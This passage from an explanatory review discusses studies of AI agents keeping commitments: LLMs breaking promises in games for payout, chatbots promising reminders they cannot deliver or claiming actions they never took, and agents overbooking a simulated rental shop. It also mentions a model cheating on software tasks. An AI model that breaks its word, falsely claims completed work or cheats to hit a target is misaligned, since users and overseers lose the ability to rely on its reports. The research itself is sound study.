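| Sabotaging | Doesn't raise it | No benefit | 19.3% |

The models were about half as likely to take a gain that hurt the group as one that didn't. But the labels for whether a gain hurts the group assume that everybody else keeps their word. In another game, a player who volunteers gets 0, and one who doesn't gets 1 if somebody else volunteers. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets −5. If two of the three players have announced that they will volunteer and one backs out, she gains 1 and nobody loses, so her choice is labelled win-win. But if both back out for the same reason, as copies of one model easily could, all three get −5.

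The prompt gave the models a utility function in which a promise has no value of its own. A model that maximises its payout is therefore doing what it was told, like an agent whose designer left an obligation off the list. The experiment does show that most of these models didn't add a large weight for the promise themselves. A model that breaks its word to gain 2.5 tokens is treating keeping it as worth less than 2.5 tokens, at least with this prompt.

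Shi and colleagues also assigned the announcements, so the models never chose to promise anything. The researchers expect that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break one of its own. That seems plausible, but a model might treat an assigned announcement as just another fact about the game. Letting the models make their own promises, without instructing them to maximise payouts, would be a better test of how they treat customers.

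Another language model rated the reasoning behind 20,428 of the broken promises. In most cases, it found little or no sign that the model that broke the promise had noticed doing so. Shi and colleagues conclude that the usual failure is careless pursuit of the payout rather than deliberate deception. However, the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed without writing it down.

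Newer versions have replaced most of these models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on software tasks, which shows that a more recent model can still break the rules to meet a target.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

An agent with suitable priorities will still let people down if it promises things it can't do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies a chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" when it won't run again until the user writes. The paper calls this an empty commitment because none of the chatbot's tools could carry it out. The chatbot is like the agent with ten hours that promises a twelve-hour job, except that more time wouldn't help.

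The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for things like reminders, callbacks and remembering a preference for next time. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered them with different sets of tools available. A reply failed if the model promised something it couldn't do, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or promised something possible but didn't call the tool needed to do it.

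| What the agent had | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to a human team | 23.7% |

Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first added a few facts to the prompt, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second told the model to call the right tool or admit that it couldn't help. The third checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

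| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Wrongly refused requests with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

A quarter of replies without tools still failed after the models were told the facts about their own limits, which suggests that not knowing those limits wasn't the only cause. Training may also contribute, because a person rating answers sees a helpful promise and not the missing reminder, but the experiment doesn't test this. Rewriting the replies works better, though it only makes them honest and doesn't set the reminder.

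The newer GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies without tools, and usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. It also judged all the replies, including its own, so an independent check would be useful. It judged the open-weight models' replies more strictly than human reviewers did. If every failure that the reviewers would have disputed counts as acceptable, the 45.9% failure rate falls to about 31.5%. The failure rate also depends on the requests. Without tools, it was 51.7% for templates that Tang and colleagues wrote and 26.2% for requests based on real commands to voice assistants.

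These failures have little to do with how much the agent values one promise over another. They still matter for choosing between promises, because every method in the earlier sections assumes that the agent could keep each promise on its own. An agent that makes an impossible promise will break it no matter how much weight it gives to keeping it.

### A rental shop with too little equipment

Only one of these experiments makes an agent deal with the consequences of its own commitments over a long period. In *OutfitterBench*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had seven models each run a simulated shop in Beijing that rents out camping and picnic equipment. The shop is open for 200 days and gets about 1,100 reservation requests, as well as walk-in customers. The agent sets prices, accepts bookings, buys and sells equipment, and can cancel a booking if it pays compensation. A fixed limit on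 the money tied up in equipment stops it from just buying more of everything.

The shop is initially worth 3,397 yuan. Its final score is its cash plus the resale value of its equipment, minus what it owes. Each model ran the shop once in each of two simulated worlds with different customers. For comparison, Huang and colleagues wrote a simple program called Calendar, which stocks twelve products at fixed prices and accepts a booking only if the rent exceeds the cleaning cost and the equipment should be available.

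| Agent | Gain in world 1 (yuan) | Gain in world 2 (yuan) | Average gain (yuan) | Bookings served | Bookings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 2,460 | 2,653 | 2,557 | 253.5 | 95.9% |
| Calendar | 1,104 | 1,135 | 1,120 | 156.5 | 91.7% |
| GPT 6 Luna | 1,237 | 658 | 947 | 206.5 | 93.8% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 1,198 | 274 | 736 | 263 | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 610 | 662 | 636 | 296.5 | 90.7% |
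| Kimi K3 | 403 | −94 | 155 | 238.5 | 80.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 120 | −582 | −231 | 243.5 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −645 | −502 | −573 | 294.5 | 79.1% |

The last two columns are averages over both worlds, and the last one leaves out bookings that customers cancelled for their own reasons. Only Sol beat Calendar in both worlds. Opus and DeepSeek served the most bookings but ended well behind Sol.

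### Accepting bookings the shop can't serve

When a tent comes back, the shop has to clean it, so nobody else can rent it that day. Every agent's prompt stated this rule. The simulation let agents confirm bookings without checking whether the equipment would be ready, so the agents had to plan for that themselves.

At the end of each day, Huang and colleagues checked what share of accepted bookings would not have enough equipment under current plans. The share averaged between 6% and 9% for Sol, Luna and Opus, and between 21% and 34% for the other four. Those four also left an earlier booking short of equipment in 14% to 20% of their relevant new confirmations, compared with 2% to 5% for the first three.

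In one such failure, DeepSeek's records show that it first identified only one usable chair for a customer who needed three, because the others were due back that same day. It then took its own earlier confirmation of the booking as evidence that the shop could reuse chairs on the day they came back, and it carried this conclusion over to the next day. The chairs arrived on time but were still being cleaned when the customer came. DeepSeek had correctly applied the rule against same-day reuse on earlier days.

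Sol made a similar mistake when it promised its only long-running lantern to two customers for overlapping dates. It had looked up the first booking just before accepting the second. Both bookings were already in its records, so the mistake didn't involve a forecast.

The agent started a new session each day and had to look up its old notes, so the set-up required a lot of record-keeping. *NeuroState-Bench* (Jia, 2026) gives separate evidence that success can hide this kind of weakness. In one of its 144 tasks, a model has to remember which courier meets the original requirements after later notes make another one look suitable. One model named the right courier but answered all three extra questions about the task wrongly. When Jia ranked 32 combinations of model and set-up by their answers to the extra questions instead of by task success, 31 changed position. The questions were separate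 from the main attempt, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model had lost track while doing the task. Still, a developer who checks only whether an agent kept its commitments could miss that it sometimes did so by luck.

### Misjudging which uses are worth keeping

Opus kept most of its bookings but earned only a quarter as much as Sol, partly because it charged less. Huang and colleagues found 77 pairs of bookings in which both agents served the same customer request with the same equipment on the same dates. Opus charged less in 75 of them, and its total rent was 30% to 37% lower. For example, Opus earned 33 yuan from each of two four-day bookings for a table, chairs and cookware, while Sol earned 60 from each. Opus later turned down other offers because it had already promised the cookware.

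Luna protected its bookings too broadly. It stopped walk-in customers from renting a sleeping pad for the twelve days before a booking, although a customer could have rented the pad and returned it a week before it was needed. On 31% of the days that Huang and colleagues sampled, Luna could have loosened such a limit slightly and earned more without leaving a booking short, compared with 12.5% for Sol. The average gain was under 2 yuan a day, so this explains only a small part of the difference between Luna and Sol.

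Luna was also slow to act on its own analysis. It owned a comfortable chair that cost about 103 yuan and found a similar one for about 36. It worked out how to pay for the cheaper chairs but didn't buy any for more than two months.

The compensation each agent paid helps separate the two kinds of failure. GLM paid 1,337 yuan more than Sol on average, nearly half of its 2,788-yuan shortfall. Opus paid 231 yuan more, about 12% of its shortfall. These shares are rough because broken bookings have other costs, such as lost rent. But they suggest that GLM mainly needed to stop promising equipment it didn't have, while Opus needed a better idea of what its equipment was worth.

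Neither failure shows that an agent had the wrong final goal, because the prompt specified exactly what to maximise. The agent had to work out each booking's weight from that goal by estimating what else the equipment could earn. Opus's low prices had the same effect as a wrong weight, but they came from a poor estimate rather than a wrong utility.

Even the weaker agents could weigh two commitments well once they saw the conflict. DeepSeek found that it had promised the same sleeping bag and pad to two customers, one paying 13.20 yuan and the other 73.50. It kept the larger booking and cancelled the smaller one, which cost it about 21 yuan (7.86 in compensation plus the lost payment). This was clearly right under the scoring rules, but they don't count loss of reputation, so the cancellation might have cost more in a real shop.

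### How far two runs can take us

Each model ran only once in each world, so luck could account for many of the differences. If two models were equally good, a given one would come out ahead in both worlds a quarter of the time. The order of the middle group changed from Luna, MiMo, Opus in the first world to Opus, Luna, MiMo in the second, and MiMo's gain fell by 924 yuan. These results don't show that Luna is better than Opus at running a shop.

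Sol's lead is more convincing. It beat the next-best model by more than 1,200 yuan in each world, which is more than any model's result changed between worlds. The division into reliable and unreliable planners was also the same in both worlds, with Sol, Luna and Opus making the fewest bookings without enough equipment. If all seven models were equally reliable, there would be a 1 in 35 chance of the same three doing best the second time.

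The agents also could not write and run their own programs. One that could might have used the methods described earlier to build a schedule and avoid many of the conflicts. A useful next test would give every model Calendar's check on whether equipment will be free. The check would probably help GLM and DeepSeek the most. It would help Opus much less, because Opus could still rent out its cookware too cheaply.
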